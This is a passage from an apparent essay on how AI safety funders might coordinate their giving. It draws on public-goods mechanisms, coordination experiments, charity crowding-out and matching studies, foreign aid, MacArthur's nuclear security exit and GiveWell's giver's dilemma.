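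Donors can still gain by misstating what they value. A donor who expects others to fund a charity anyway does best by bidding nothing, and a donor can also understate interest in one charity to steer other people's money towards another. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, even with one charity and two donors, no mechanism can always fund a charity efficiently without outside money while leaving every donor at least as well off, on average, as if they had stayed out. They also find cases where an efficient mechanism is possible for two charities together but not for either alone. This is some reason to negotiate over several routes at once, but it does not show that such a mechanism exists for AI safety.

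### Contracts that take effect only if enough donors sign

An *assurance contract* is a simpler conditional offer in which donors pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a set level. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that must build a dike six feet high to stop a flood, where any lower dike is useless. Someone who helps when too few others do loses 100 in wasted effort. If everyone helps, each person gains 900, but someone who stays at home while the others build the dike gains 950.

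The contract removes the risk of wasted effort because work starts only when enough people have agreed. It does not by itself stop people from staying at home. If the mayor lets work start only when every resident has signed, nobody can free-ride, but a resident who expects anyone else to refuse has no reason to sign.

Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a bonus, paid to those who signed if the contract fails. When the contract needs every resident's signature, each resident does better by signing, whatever the others do. If the others all sign, a resident who signs gets a dike worth more than the price, and if somebody else refuses, the resident gets the bonus. Everyone therefore signs, and the promoter never has to pay the bonus. When the contract needs only some of the residents, the dike still gets built in the equilibria Tabarrok finds, but the residents who don't sign free-ride.

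When routes are complementary, the contract has to cover all of them. In the earlier standoff, a contract to fund only A would raise the chance of safety by 0.05, too little for either funder to sign, but a contract to fund both routes would raise it by 0.35. Tabarrok's proof applies to this package as it does to a single dike, provided the package is worth more to each funder than its price. The contract would also help with Ruth's doubts in the weakest-link case, because she could still give 25 if Omar refused to sign for 100.

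The result is weaker when the promoter does not know how much each donor values the good. Tabarrok calculates that when there are many donors and their values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the contract a profit-seeking promoter would offer succeeds only half the time. When the values of 100 donors cluster more closely, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. A promoter of AI safety contracts would know the few large funders well, but those funders differ widely in what they value.

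Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) raise a more basic objection in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They argue that Tabarrok's result requires the value of the good to jump at one exact level of funding, and that donors can underfund by any amount if the value rises smoothly, even if steeply. A dike has such a jump, and a new secure computing facility might, but a research field doesn't because it can nearly always manage with one fewer researcher. For most safety work, a contract would therefore have to set its own all-or-nothing target, and funders might doubt that the promoter would refuse to go ahead at 95% of that target.

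### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues propose *quadratic funding*, which needs a sponsor to add money based on both the number of donors and the size of their gifts. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. For example, a project with two gifts of $25 receives (5 + 5)² = $100, and the sponsor pays the extra $50. The sponsor adds nothing to a single gift of $50.

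Quadratic funding can remove free-riding completely. When Ruth and Omar funded one route and each valued safety at 20 × √S, they gave 100 in total, although 400 would have been best. Now each gives 100 and the sponsor adds 200, for a total of 400. Each donor keeps giving until one more dollar of total funding is worth only a fraction of a dollar to them, equal to their share of the sum of square roots. These fractions add up to one, so at that point one more dollar is worth exactly a dollar to all the donors together.

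Buterin and colleagues assume in their proof that public goods do not interact. The argument does not always need this assumption, because the shares add up to one on each route separately. It still works for complements if donors are already giving to every route worth funding, and if each donor has diminishing returns to money spread across all the routes. The standoff fails both conditions because nobody is giving and two grants together gain seven times as much as one. Quadratic funding would not lead either funder to give, since the first donor to a project attracts no extra money. It also would not help if Ruth could fund only A and Omar only B. For projects that are worth little until they reach a certain size, Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an assurance contract.

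The sponsor may also be unable to afford the full formula, in which case it can pay a fixed fraction of what the formula would add. Buterin and colleagues show that this still greatly reduces underfunding for a project with very many supporters, but it does little for a project with two. If the sponsor pays a tenth of the full amount, Ruth and Omar's total rises only from 100 to 121.

A small group of funders could also exploit the scheme by agreeing on their gifts. If Ruth and Omar decided together, they would do best to give 400 each. The project would receive 1,600, four times the efficient amount, and the sponsor would pay half of it. Buterin and colleagues regard collusion as perhaps the greatest challenge for their design, and acknowledge that the design works best when donors lack the close ties it is meant to foster. Large AI safety funders often know one another and discuss grants,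 so quadratic funding looks better suited to many small donors than to them.

### Putting several causes into one fund

Donors can also give to a fund that divides their money among several causes. If Ruth and Omar have fixed budgets of 6 and 4, a fund that splits everything evenly gives 5 to each route, and neither donor has to guess what the other is doing.

A fund does less well when donors also choose how much to give, because pooling their money replaces a coordination problem with free-riding. Under the weakest-link rule, the fund turns every $2 million into one more unit of safety, so Ruth and Omar stop at S = 25, as they did when both could fund both routes.

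Ghosh, Karaivanov and Oak (2007), in *A Case for Bundling Public Goods Contributions*, compare a common pool for two public goods with separate giving. They find that pooling raises donors' joint welfare when they have identical preferences or very unequal incomes, sometimes even though they give less in total. They also find that when donors have different preferences and similar incomes, pooling can reduce giving and leave them worse off. On income alone, AI safety looks like a good case for a pool, because one funder is so much larger than most others. But a large funder with enough staff has less need of somebody else's judgement, and the pool works only if that funder accepts its mix of causes.

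*Voluntary Contributions to United Charities* (Bilodeau, 1992) shows why donors might accept that mix instead of giving directly. Giving only to a united fund can be an equilibrium if the fund makes its grants after donors have given and can offset direct gifts. Sending an extra million to A then achieves nothing, because the fund gives A a million less. However, offsetting would fail once direct gifts to a cause exceeded what the fund wanted it to have. Bilodeau also warns that total donations may be lower than without the fund. In *Rival Charities* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1997), people start charities to influence the mix of public goods, and donors consider how each charity will divide their money. A fund should therefore expect to lose donors to a rival if its priorities drift from theirs.

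### A fixed budget is not a fixed total

Even for perfect complements, the equilibrium rule does not correct how much donors give. Brandt and colleagues treat each donor's budget as money already set aside for charity, so their rule corrects only how donors divide it. If Ruth and Omar can each fund both routes and also keep money for other causes, they give only 50 in total. The rule would split this evenly, with 25 for each route, but the efficient amount is 100 for each.

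The rule can also change how much donors choose to give. In the example with three routes and $3 million from each donor, suppose Ruth adds another million. If both donors always split evenly, her worst-funded route gains half a million. Under the equilibrium rule it gains only a third of a million, because Omar moves some of his money from B to C, which Ruth does not support. She therefore has less reason to add the million, even though the rule serves both donors better at their original budgets. The smaller funder in the opening example has more reason to give under the rule, because its next dollar adds a full dollar to control research instead of 50 cents.

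## Laboratory experiments on groups that must fund shared goods

The weakest-link model has many equilibria, so theory alone cannot predict how much real donors would give. Economists have studied this question by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games in which the experimenter sets the payoffs and changes one feature at a time.

### Games in which the lowest contribution counts

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. Effort costs the player money, but everyone gains when the lowest number in the group rises. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In that version, a player earned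 this many dollars per round:

payoff = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $0.90, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. When everyone has chosen the same number, nobody can gain by free-riding, because a player who cuts effort by one saves 10 cents but forfeits 20 cents in earnings. All seven common numbers are therefore equilibria, like Ruth and Omar's matched gifts.

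The players could not talk to one another and played several rounds. In the seven groups of 14 to 16 people that van Huyck and colleagues first ran, the lowest number anyone chose was 1 in every round after the third. In 12 of their 14 pairs, the lowest number reached 7. Weber combines these results with later experiments, including a successful replication with pairs. By the fifth round, the lowest number was 7 in 86% of 37 pairs but only 18% of 27 groups of three. Of the 24 groups with six or more members, 22 had a lowest number of 1 and none had a lowest number of 7.

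Small doubts about each person add up in a large group. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will independently choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. The player therefore needs to be more than 50% confident in a single partner, but more than 95% confident in each of 14 others. Ruth gave 25 instead of 100 because she had the same kind of doubt about Omar.

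Hirshleifer's expectation that people would settle on the best equilibrium thus held for pairs and failed for larger groups. The set of equilibria is the same for every group size, so it cannot explain the difference. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about one another, which the standard methods for choosing among equilibria do not capture. Myung and Romero, in *Designing Experiments with Computational Testbeds*, found that groups also fall to a lower minimum effort, and do so faster, when effort costs more.

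In AI safety, the relevant group size is the number of donors whose part of the work nobody else will fund, since each of them can hold back the total. That number is probably small, but in the experiments even groups of three did much worse than pairs.

### What helps a group reach a higher level

Weber reports that communication helps small groups, but that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can talk. In some experiments, changing the incentives improved coordination in groups of seven or eight. Weber cites Brandts and Cooper's work on how organizations overcome coordination failure, and suggests that managers could temporarily change the payoffs to make high effort easier to agree on. A time-limited offer to match other donors' grants might have a similar effect on funders.

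Weber's experiment tested whether a group that started small could stay well coordinated as it grew. Two people played first, and others joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time, until there were 12 players. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest number chosen in every earlier round. In three others, they had waited in another room without learning those numbers. Five more groups started with all 12 players.

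The lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started large, and in all three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history. Of the nine groups whose newcomers did know it, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 members and stayed there for at least two rounds. One more held at 5 and another at 3 for several rounds, and the other four fell to 1. Slow growth helped only some groups, and when Weber compared whole sessions, the differences fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

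Weber also describes an experiment in which four people acting as managers decided how fast their groups would grow. All four expanded too fast at first, and the lowest number dropped. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that coordinated on 6 and 7.

These results give established funders a reason to show new donors what they have funded and whether others kept their agreements. The results are less useful to a group that is already large and stuck at a low level of coordination, as Weber acknowledges.

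### Choosing among several projects

Players in the minimum-effort game decide only how much to contribute. In the experiment in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014), players also chose where to give. Students played in groups of four for 12 rounds, and each player received 55 tokens per round. A token kept was worth 2 points. A project needed 132 tokens, 60% of the group's total, so a group could fund only one. If a project reached that threshold, every member received 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus, usually 30 points. If it fell short, the tokens were lost. Four players who each gave 33 tokens to the same project would earn 206 points each, compared with 110 if nobody gave anything.

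Twelve groups played each version of the game:

| Projects on offer | Rounds in which a project succeeded | Average points per player |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical | 48% | 143 |
| Four, one with a higher bonus | 81% | 188 |
| Four identical, with one suggested at random | 63% | 166 |
| Four, one with a lower bonus | 38% | 130 |

In the first round, none of the 12 groups with four identical projects succeeded, while three quarters of the groups with a single project did. The groups with four projects improved once they could see where the tokens were going. They also gave less than the single-project groups, 28 tokens per player compared with 37. This fits the theory that donors waste money when they guess wrongly about one another, and that the risk of waste makes them more cautious.

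Having one clearly better project solved the problem completely. A random suggestion on the screen helped at first, with seven of the 12 groups succeeding in round one. But across the whole game, the difference between having a suggestion and having none was not statistically significant.

The most surprising result came from the last version in the table, where groups could fund the project from the first version or any of three others whose bonuses were 10 points higher. Players could easily have agreed on the lower-bonus project because it stood out, but most tried for one of the better three and often chose different ones. As a result, they earned about 30% less than players in the first version, who had only one project to fund.

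Funders can usually afford more than one project, so Corazzini and colleagues also ran a version in which each player had 220 tokens. A group could then pay for all four projects, and any player could fund one alone, though at a loss. Groups funded at least one project in 77% of rounds, but all four in only 24%. They contributed 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in the game with one project. This is roughly what the theory predicts for donors who can pay for everything. In this game each project paid off by itself. If the four had been perfect complements, only the 24% of rounds in which all four were funded would have counted, though players might then have tried harder to fund them all.

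### Letting an intermediary choose

Donors who have trouble guessing where others will give could let one person decide for them. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested this with the same thresholds and budgets but 12 projects. Four projects were equally good and the other eight were worse. Every four rounds, the experimenters changed which four were good. In some groups, the computer picked one player each round as an intermediary, and the other three could give that player tokens before anyone funded a project.

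With no intermediary, the groups funded a project in 39% of rounds. The rate was 66% when the intermediary had to spend the tokens on projects and 30% when the intermediary could keep them. The difference between 30% and 39% could easily be due to chance, but players also gave less when the intermediary could keep the tokens. Their trust in that person declined over time, and the amount they handed over fell from 76 tokens per group in the first round to 21 in the last.

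The restricted intermediary helped most when the good projects were new. In the three rounds when they were new, groups without an intermediary succeeded once in 54 attempts, and groups with a restricted one succeeded 33 times. By the last round, groups without an intermediary had learned to coordinate and did about as well. Funders who are new to AI safety, or who face a fast-changing list of projects, may therefore gain more from delegation than funders who already know one another's habits.

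This supports the idea that a common fund can replace guesswork, provided donors can rely on it to spend the money as intended. But the players all agreed on which projects were good, so the experiment did not test the effect of differing priorities, which are probably a bigger risk than theft for AI safety donors who let evaluators choose. The intermediary also charged nothing, though players earned about 22% more with a restricted intermediary than with none, so they would still have been better off after paying modest running costs.

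### Following the richest player

When donors disagree about which project is best, the richest donor's favourite can become the obvious one to coordinate on. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, gave the four members of a group 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens. Each member had a different favourite among four good projects. Each of these projects paid a bonus of 39 points to the member who favoured it and 27 to each of the others, so all four were equally good for the group as a whole.

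When these groups funded a project, it was the richest player's favourite about 96% of the time. In the first round, before they had seen anyone's gifts, the three poorer players together already gave an average of 42 tokens to the richest player's favourite and 23 to the next most popular project.

This habit helped the groups, which succeeded in 57% of rounds when players had different favourites and different budgets, but in only 34% when they had different favourites and equal budgets. The richest player also paid the most. In the more successful groups, that player gave about 62 tokens per round and the poorest gave about 24, and their earnings did not differ significantly. Across all versions of the experiment, only two of the 60 groups switched projects, while 49 only ever funded one and nine never succeeded.

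In a newer experiment, *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) changed the order in which people gave. They studied 360 people in groups of one rich player with 76 tokens and three poorer players with 48 each. The rich player had one favourite project. In half the groups, the poorer players shared a different favourite, and in the other half they liked three other projects equally. The table gives the share of rounds in which a group funded any project and, in brackets, the share in which it funded the rich player's favourite.

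| When the rich player gives | Poorer players like three projects equally | Poorer players share one favourite |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the others | 48% (34%) | 59% (0%) |
| First | 76% (60%) | 71% (31%) |
| Last | 63% (38%) | 79% (19%) |

Groups succeeded more often overall when players took turns, as Ruth and Omar's wrong guesses about their fixed budgets would suggest. A rich player who gave first showed a divided group which project to fund, while one who gave last could top up a project that the others had nearly funded. The best order seemed to depend on whether the others already agreed, although the gap between 71% and 79% is too small to confirm this.

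In the groups where the poorer players had no single favourite project, the rich player gave about 61 tokens to successful projects whether giving first or last. In a one-off game, whoever gives first could try to leave the others to provide most of the funding, but repeated play may have deterred the rich player from doing this.

The rich player's influence also had a limit. When the poorer players shared a favourite, groups funded it more often than the rich player's favourite, whatever the order. Smaller AI safety funders might likewise draw attention to a neglected route by publicly agreeing on it. However, the three poorer players had 144 tokens between them, almost twice as many as the rich player and enough to fund a project by themselves. Smaller AI safety funders may not have that advantage over the largest one.

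### How far the results apply to AI safety funders

Participants in the four threshold experiments were mainly Italian undergraduates who typically earned 14 to 20 euros. Corazzini and Cotton worked on all four, so the similar results are not fully independent replications. The success rates also depend on the payoffs. Corazzini and colleagues note that groups in an older experiment by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker reached the threshold only 15% to 31% of the time, and suggest that the larger bonus in their own experiment explains the difference. Comparisons between versions of a game are therefore more informative than the success rates themselves.

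Professional funders can talk, publish their plans and make grants conditional on other grants, while the students in these experiments had to guess what the others would do. Funders also often learn that a project is short of money before they have lost anything. These differences suggest that funders would accidentally fail to coordinate less often than the students did.

In other ways, the players had an easier task than AI safety funders do. They knew what each project would pay, and after every round they saw whether it had succeeded. Much of their improvement came from this feedback. An AI safety funder may wait years to learn whether a grant did any good, and may never learn whether it made a catastrophe less likely. The players also came together on one project because they could all see that it was better, whereas funders who disagree about the main risks have no such project to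 settle on.

The biggest difference is that the projects in the threshold experiments were mostly rivals. A group could usually afford only one, so it did well when everyone gave to the same project. When routes are complements, giving to the same one can be a problem, because smaller funders who follow the largest funder to its favourite route may fund that route well and leave the others with little or no money.

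AI safety funders must divide their money among complementary routes without controlling what the others do, and none of these experiments put a group in that position. In the minimum-effort game, contributions are complementary, but each player controls only one of them and cannot move effort to the weakest part. Participants in Elga and colleagues' experiment divided money among complementary risks, but each controlled the whole budget.

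## Field evidence from charity, foreign aid and nuclear security

Donors to real charities know far less than players in laboratory games. Most don't know how much government money a charity receives, for example, so it is doubtful that they give less when that amount rises, although the standard model predicts they will.

### When a charity wins a grant

When American charities receive government grants, private giving to them falls, mostly because the charities cut back on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied the tax returns of 8,062 charities, mainly in social services, from 1985 to 2002. A simple comparison of grants and donations does not show this fall, because events such as hurricanes often increase both. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked only at changes in grants that they could link to the seniority of a state's members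 of Congress, which should affect public money but not private generosity.

Each extra dollar of government grants to charities reduced private donations by an estimated 76 cents. The charities spent 14 cents less on fundraising for each grant dollar. Since a dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, that cut alone would have reduced donations by about 80 cents, which implies that donors' own reaction to the grant raised donations by about 4 cents. After losing 76 cents in donations and saving 14 cents on fundraising, a charity had about 38 cents more to spend for each dollar it was granted.

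These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 cents to $1.34 for the fall in donations per dollar granted. They also depend on which charities the sample includes. When Andreoni and Payne added environmental charities, donations fell by more than a dollar for each dollar granted, and donors choosing to give less explained 28% of the fall. But reduced fundraising explained most of the fall in every version they tried.

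When a government grant reduces private donations, the remedy depends on the cause. If donors withdraw because they think the charity no longer needs them, the government can do little. If the charity has stopped asking, the government can make its grant conditional on continued fundraising. Similarly, an AI safety research group funded entirely by one foundation may stop applying to others. The other foundations then give it nothing, which looks like free-riding even though they never decided to free-ride. The first foundation could avoid this by asking the group to keep applying elsewhere.

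### Donors who know about the grant

Foundations seem to react to government grants differently from the general public. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Crowding Oot*, repeated the analysis with more than 13,000 Canadian charities, whose tax filings separate individuals' gifts from money given by foundations and other charities. Total crowding out was between 83% and 98%, again mostly because charities reduced their fundraising. If fundraising had stayed the same, individuals would have given more after a government grant, while foundations and other charities would have given less. This drop in giving by foundations and other charities accounted for about a third of all the crowding out.

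Andreoni and Payne suggest that individuals, who know little about a charity, treat the grant as a sign of quality. A foundation has already examined the charity, so it mainly learns from the grant that its own money is less needed. The filings don't show how much fundraising was aimed at each kind of donor. The split between individuals and foundations therefore depends partly on the assumption that charities divided their fundraising so that the last dollar spent on each kind brought in the same amount.

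AI safety funders are much more like these foundations than like the individuals, so they probably do cut back when somebody else funds a grantee. This need not hurt the field, because a foundation that withdraws from a well-funded group working on route A can move the money to route B, where it may do more good if the routes are complements. Withdrawing does harm the field when the money leaves AI safety altogether, or when several funders each withdraw because they expect another to stay.

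Laboratory and field studies disagree about crowding out. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier estimates and found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent decrease in private donations in experiments, but a 6-cent increase in other data. Part of the difference may come from events such as hurricanes, which raise both government support and private donations and so hide crowding out in simple comparisons. Another likely reason is that experimenters tell participants about the support, while most real donors never hear of it. If so, the laboratory figure may be the better guide to professional funders, who read one another's grant announcements.

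Even informed funders may not withdraw when a grant pays for something new. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to a British programme that distributed National Lottery money. They compared successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision, and checked the result on borderline cases. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20% on average in the years that followed.

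Among charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each pound of lottery grant money added almost exactly a pound to total income over about five years, so other income barely changed on balance. For charities with incomes up to £1 million, the estimate was £1.64, though the data are also consistent with £1. The study found no clear effect on the largest charities, but a typical grant was less than 1% of their income, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

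Most of these grants paid for new activities, and Andreoni and colleagues think they may have worked as seed money, covering the fixed costs of a project that other donors could then support. Many AI safety organizations are small and new, so a first grant to one of them may attract other funders. A similar grant to an established organization would be more likely to replace money that other funders would have given.

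### Lead gifts and matching offers

A large donor can try to bring in others by announcing its own gift or offering to match theirs. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching in letters to more than 50,000 people who had previously given to an American nonprofit. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself. A match of $2 or $3 for every dollar given worked no better than a match of $1.

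The effect of matching varies widely around the average. J-PAL, a research centre that summarizes such experiments, reports that the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and did little in the others. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) describes an experiment with letters to nearly 20,000 previous donors to a charity. Some versions of the offer reduced giving, such as a match of less than one dollar for each dollar given, combined with a suggested gift of $75.

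The people in Karlan and List's comparison group heard nothing about a large donor. The 19% therefore combines the effect of the match with the effect of learning that somebody rich supports the charity. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two with the help of the Bavarian State Opera, which wrote to recent ticket buyers to ask for money for a music project for disadvantaged children. They randomly assigned 14,000 people to four versions of the letter:

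| What the letter said about a large donor | Average gift | Average gift plus match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €74 | €74 |
| Has given €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Will add 50 cents per euro, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| Will add €1 per euro, up to €60,000 | €92 | €185 |

About 4% of people in each group gave, with no clear differences between groups. Announcing the €60,000 gift nearly doubled the average donation. People gave less when the same €60,000 was offered as a match than when it was simply announced, and the more generous match did no better than the smaller one.

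The one-for-one match looks successful compared with not mentioning the large donor, since the average gift was €92 rather than €74. It looks much worse if the large donor would have given the €60,000 anyway. With 100 other donors, announcing the large gift brings the opera about €13,200 from them on top of the €60,000. The match brings in about €9,200 from them and another €9,200 from the large donor, who keeps the rest of the €60,000.

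Matching does better in some other settings. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* reports that a match raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, and attributes this to poorer donors' greater sensitivity to price. In *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025) pooled 26 experimental papers on matches and rebates. Their estimates imply that a one-for-one match raises what donors themselves pay by a little under a fifth, close to Karlan and List's result. But they also found signs that studies with weak results go unpublished, and correcting for this roughly halved the combined average response to matches and rebates.

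Giving $50 with a one-for-one match costs a donor the same as giving $100 and getting a $50 rebate, and the charity receives $100 either way. People nevertheless respond much more strongly to the match, and Clochard and colleagues also found that this gap is larger in the laboratory than in the field. One reason they suggest is that many field experiments involve experienced donors, who may recognize that the two offers are equivalent. Professional funders should recognize this too, so presenting a subsidy as a match rather than a rebate is unlikely to sway them.

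The signal of quality does carry over to AI safety funding, at least for newcomers. In a later pair of experiments with an international development charity, published in 2020, Karlan and List found that a match from the Gates Foundation raised more than one from an anonymous donor. They think people took the foundation's name as a sign that the charity was good. An AI company employee giving away money for the first time might follow Coefficient Giving in the same way. A foundation with its own specialists would learn less from the name, and might conclude that the grantee no longer needed help.

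The opera also told people in its letter that the €60,000 was "not enough to fund the project completely", and more money could always pay for more events. A large AI safety funder that wants others to contribute may have to make clear how much it is leaving unfunded. None of these experiments tested whether such announcements draw donors away from neglected causes, because each raised money for a single charity.

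### Governments that promised to divide the work

Foreign aid is in some ways a closer comparison. A few large donors, whose professional staff meet regularly, fund the same countries year after year. Those countries often need several things at once, such as clinics, roads to reach them and officials to run them.

Economists often measure how thinly donors spread their aid with a *fragmentation index*, the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of aid to a country come from different donors. It equals 1 minus the sum of the donors' squared shares. The index is 0.75 if four donors each provide a quarter of the aid, but 0.48 if one provides 70% and the other three provide 10% each.

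Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, explain how fragmented aid can weaken a recipient government's administration. Each donor wants its own projects to succeed, so it hires capable officials away from the government to run them. This weakens the administration that every other project depends on. A donor with a small share of the projects can ignore this harm because it falls mostly on other donors' projects, whereas a donor that funds most of the projects holds back. Using data for 1982 to 2001, they found that bureaucratic quality tended to decline more where aid was more fragmented. This fits their explanation, but a comparison between countries cannot rule out other causes.

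In AI safety, skilled people could be the same kind of shared resource. If a small funder pays for a new organization that recruits the best researchers from three existing ones, the funders of those three bear much of the loss. A funder that supports all four has more reason to consider whether the new organization is worth that loss. The models of free-riding leave out this advantage of having one dominant funder.

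Aid donors know about these problems, and in the Paris Declaration of 2005 they promised to coordinate their work and divide it better. In 2007, the European Union adopted a voluntary code of conduct under which each member would aim to work in no more than three sectors in any one recipient country, but aid donors' work continued to overlap.

Fuchs, Nunnenkamp and Öhler (2015) concluded in *Why Donors of Foreign Aid Do Not Coordinate* that competition for export markets was a major obstacle to coordination. A government that leaves a country or sector to other donors avoids duplication, but it may also lose political goodwill and business for its exporters. Each donor therefore had reasons to stay, although all of them wanted less overlap in general.

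Dividing the work should be easier for AI safety funders than for aid donors, because there are fewer large funders and private foundations have no exporters to protect. But a foundation may still want to work in a prominent area, perhaps because it gives access to policymakers or because the foundation's own donors care about it. In laboratory experiments, communication helped small groups whose members all wanted the same outcome. Aid donors could communicate freely, but this did not settle who would give up what. A record of one AI safety funder leaving an area because another had taken it on is therefore much stronger evidence of a balanced portfolio than a general promise to coordinate.

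### When the largest funder leaves

Nuclear security had nearly the opposite problem, because it depended heavily on one private donor. The MacArthur Foundation had supported international security work since 1984 and supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support for the field at $460 million over three decades, and at $100 million for 2015 to 2020. Major recipients included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Some organizations relied on MacArthur for a large part of their annual budgets.

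MacArthur had made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", large programmes with a limited life and a review halfway through. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* (2022) reported that the foundation decided to wind the programme down after the review. MacArthur announced the decision in February 2021 and said it would leave the field when its last grants ended in 2023, which gave grantees between two and three years to find other money. The FTX Future Fund's grantees had no such notice when the fund collapsed in November 2022.

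The foundation also tapered its spending. According to MacArthur's evaluation, the final grants totaled roughly $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year, compared with about $17 million a year from 2015 to 2020. Some of this was flexible support for the organizations the rest of the field relied on, to keep them going while they looked for other funders. But MacArthur also used the final grants to start new work, including a research network to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence and efforts to bring new people into the field. Any of that new work that was meant to last would need another funder almost as soon as it began.

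Other funders replaced some of the money. In June 2022, Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even after allowing for new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. MacArthur's final giving was $10 million a year, so this would mean that new funders were replacing about half. Toma added that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was badly underfunded to begin with, and that small, restricted grants give organizations less freedom than large commitments over several years. So replacing every dollar through many small grants could still have left grantees worse off.

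The results were mixed. The evaluation found that many of the field's core organizations had made progress on funding and on their financial instability. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that MacArthur's staff had guided them through the exit and helped them find other money. But they also said that nuclear security was struggling the most of the fields MacArthur was leaving around that time, because of its small base. Meanwhile, the need for the work had grown. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the announcement, and the evaluation says that the programme ended at "a sensitive moment" of heightened global risk.

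The simplest model of giving predicts a better outcome, since Ruth would have replaced all of Omar's money if he had stopped funding their single route. A remaining donor will do this only if they are rich enough and value the work as much as the donor who left. In nuclear security, the remaining funders were mostly smaller than MacArthur and had their own priorities. Good notice gave them time to plan but didn't increase their budgets.

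AI safety also has one dominant funder, but it has more new donors than nuclear security had in 2021, so the field as a whole might recover more easily if that funder left. A route that few of the new donors understand or want to support would have worse prospects. If the routes are strong complements, other funders would have more reason to fill the gap than the nuclear funders had, but they would need to notice it and be able to judge the work.

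## How large donors have reasoned about smaller ones

If a large foundation fills every funding gap it finds, other donors have little reason to give to the same work, but holding back to keep them involved may leave some good projects without enough money. GiveWell and Good Ventures began discussing this problem publicly in 2014, while deciding how much Good Ventures should give to the health charities GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving began as a project within GiveWell, and people still use the terms of that debate when they argue about AI safety grants.

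### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who want to support the same charity and can each afford to fund it fully. If either learns that the other plans to fund it, they can give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to say nothing and wait. GiveWell thought that, ideally, they would be honest with each other and split the cost equally.

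Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100, and charity X needs $100. Both value a dollar given to X at 1, a dollar given to their own second choice at 0.6, and a dollar given to the other's second choice at 0. If Alice funds X alone, she gets 100, while Bob gets the same 100 plus 60 from giving to his second choice. If they split the cost, each has $50 left for their own second choice, which adds 30, for a total of 130 each.

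| | Bob gives to X | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to X | 130 each | Alice 100, Bob 160 |
| Alice waits | Alice 160, Bob 100 | 60 each |

This is a game of *chicken*, in which each player's best choice is the opposite of the other's. If Bob gives, Alice gains by waiting, and if he waits, she does better to pay for X herself than to leave it unfunded. Their situation would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, the game people often compare free-riding to, only if each preferred their private option to X. Each would then do better by holding back whatever the other did. If they valued the private option at 1.2 per dollar, for example, each would get 120 if both waited and only 100 by paying for X alone. Two funders who each rank policy work a close second are in that position.

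In the game of chicken, the donors mostly disagree about who should pay. Their combined payoff is 260 whether one or both of them pay, and if they took turns funding good charities alone, each would average 130. They lose value only if both wait, which reduces the combined payoff to 120 and can easily happen if neither knows what the other will do. In one equilibrium, each gives with probability 4/7, X gets nothing about 18% of the time, and each donor has an expected payoff of about 117.

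A donor can gain by making a commitment first. If Alice convinces Bob that she will never fund X, he pays for it and she gets 160. But if both make that promise and keep it, each gets 60. If she instead promises to pay the full cost, Bob can rely on her and keep his money. If she promises to pay exactly half, Bob does best by paying the other half, which gives him 130, compared with at most 110 if he leaves X half-funded.

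A donor gains by giving last only while the other donor does not know her plans. Suppose Alice and Bob both want X to be funded. If Bob does not know that Alice is interested, he funds X, and at the end of the year she can spend her money elsewhere. Once he knows that she always fills whatever gap remains, he leaves X to her, and she funds all of it. GiveWell therefore wanted rules under which donors could safely reveal their plans.

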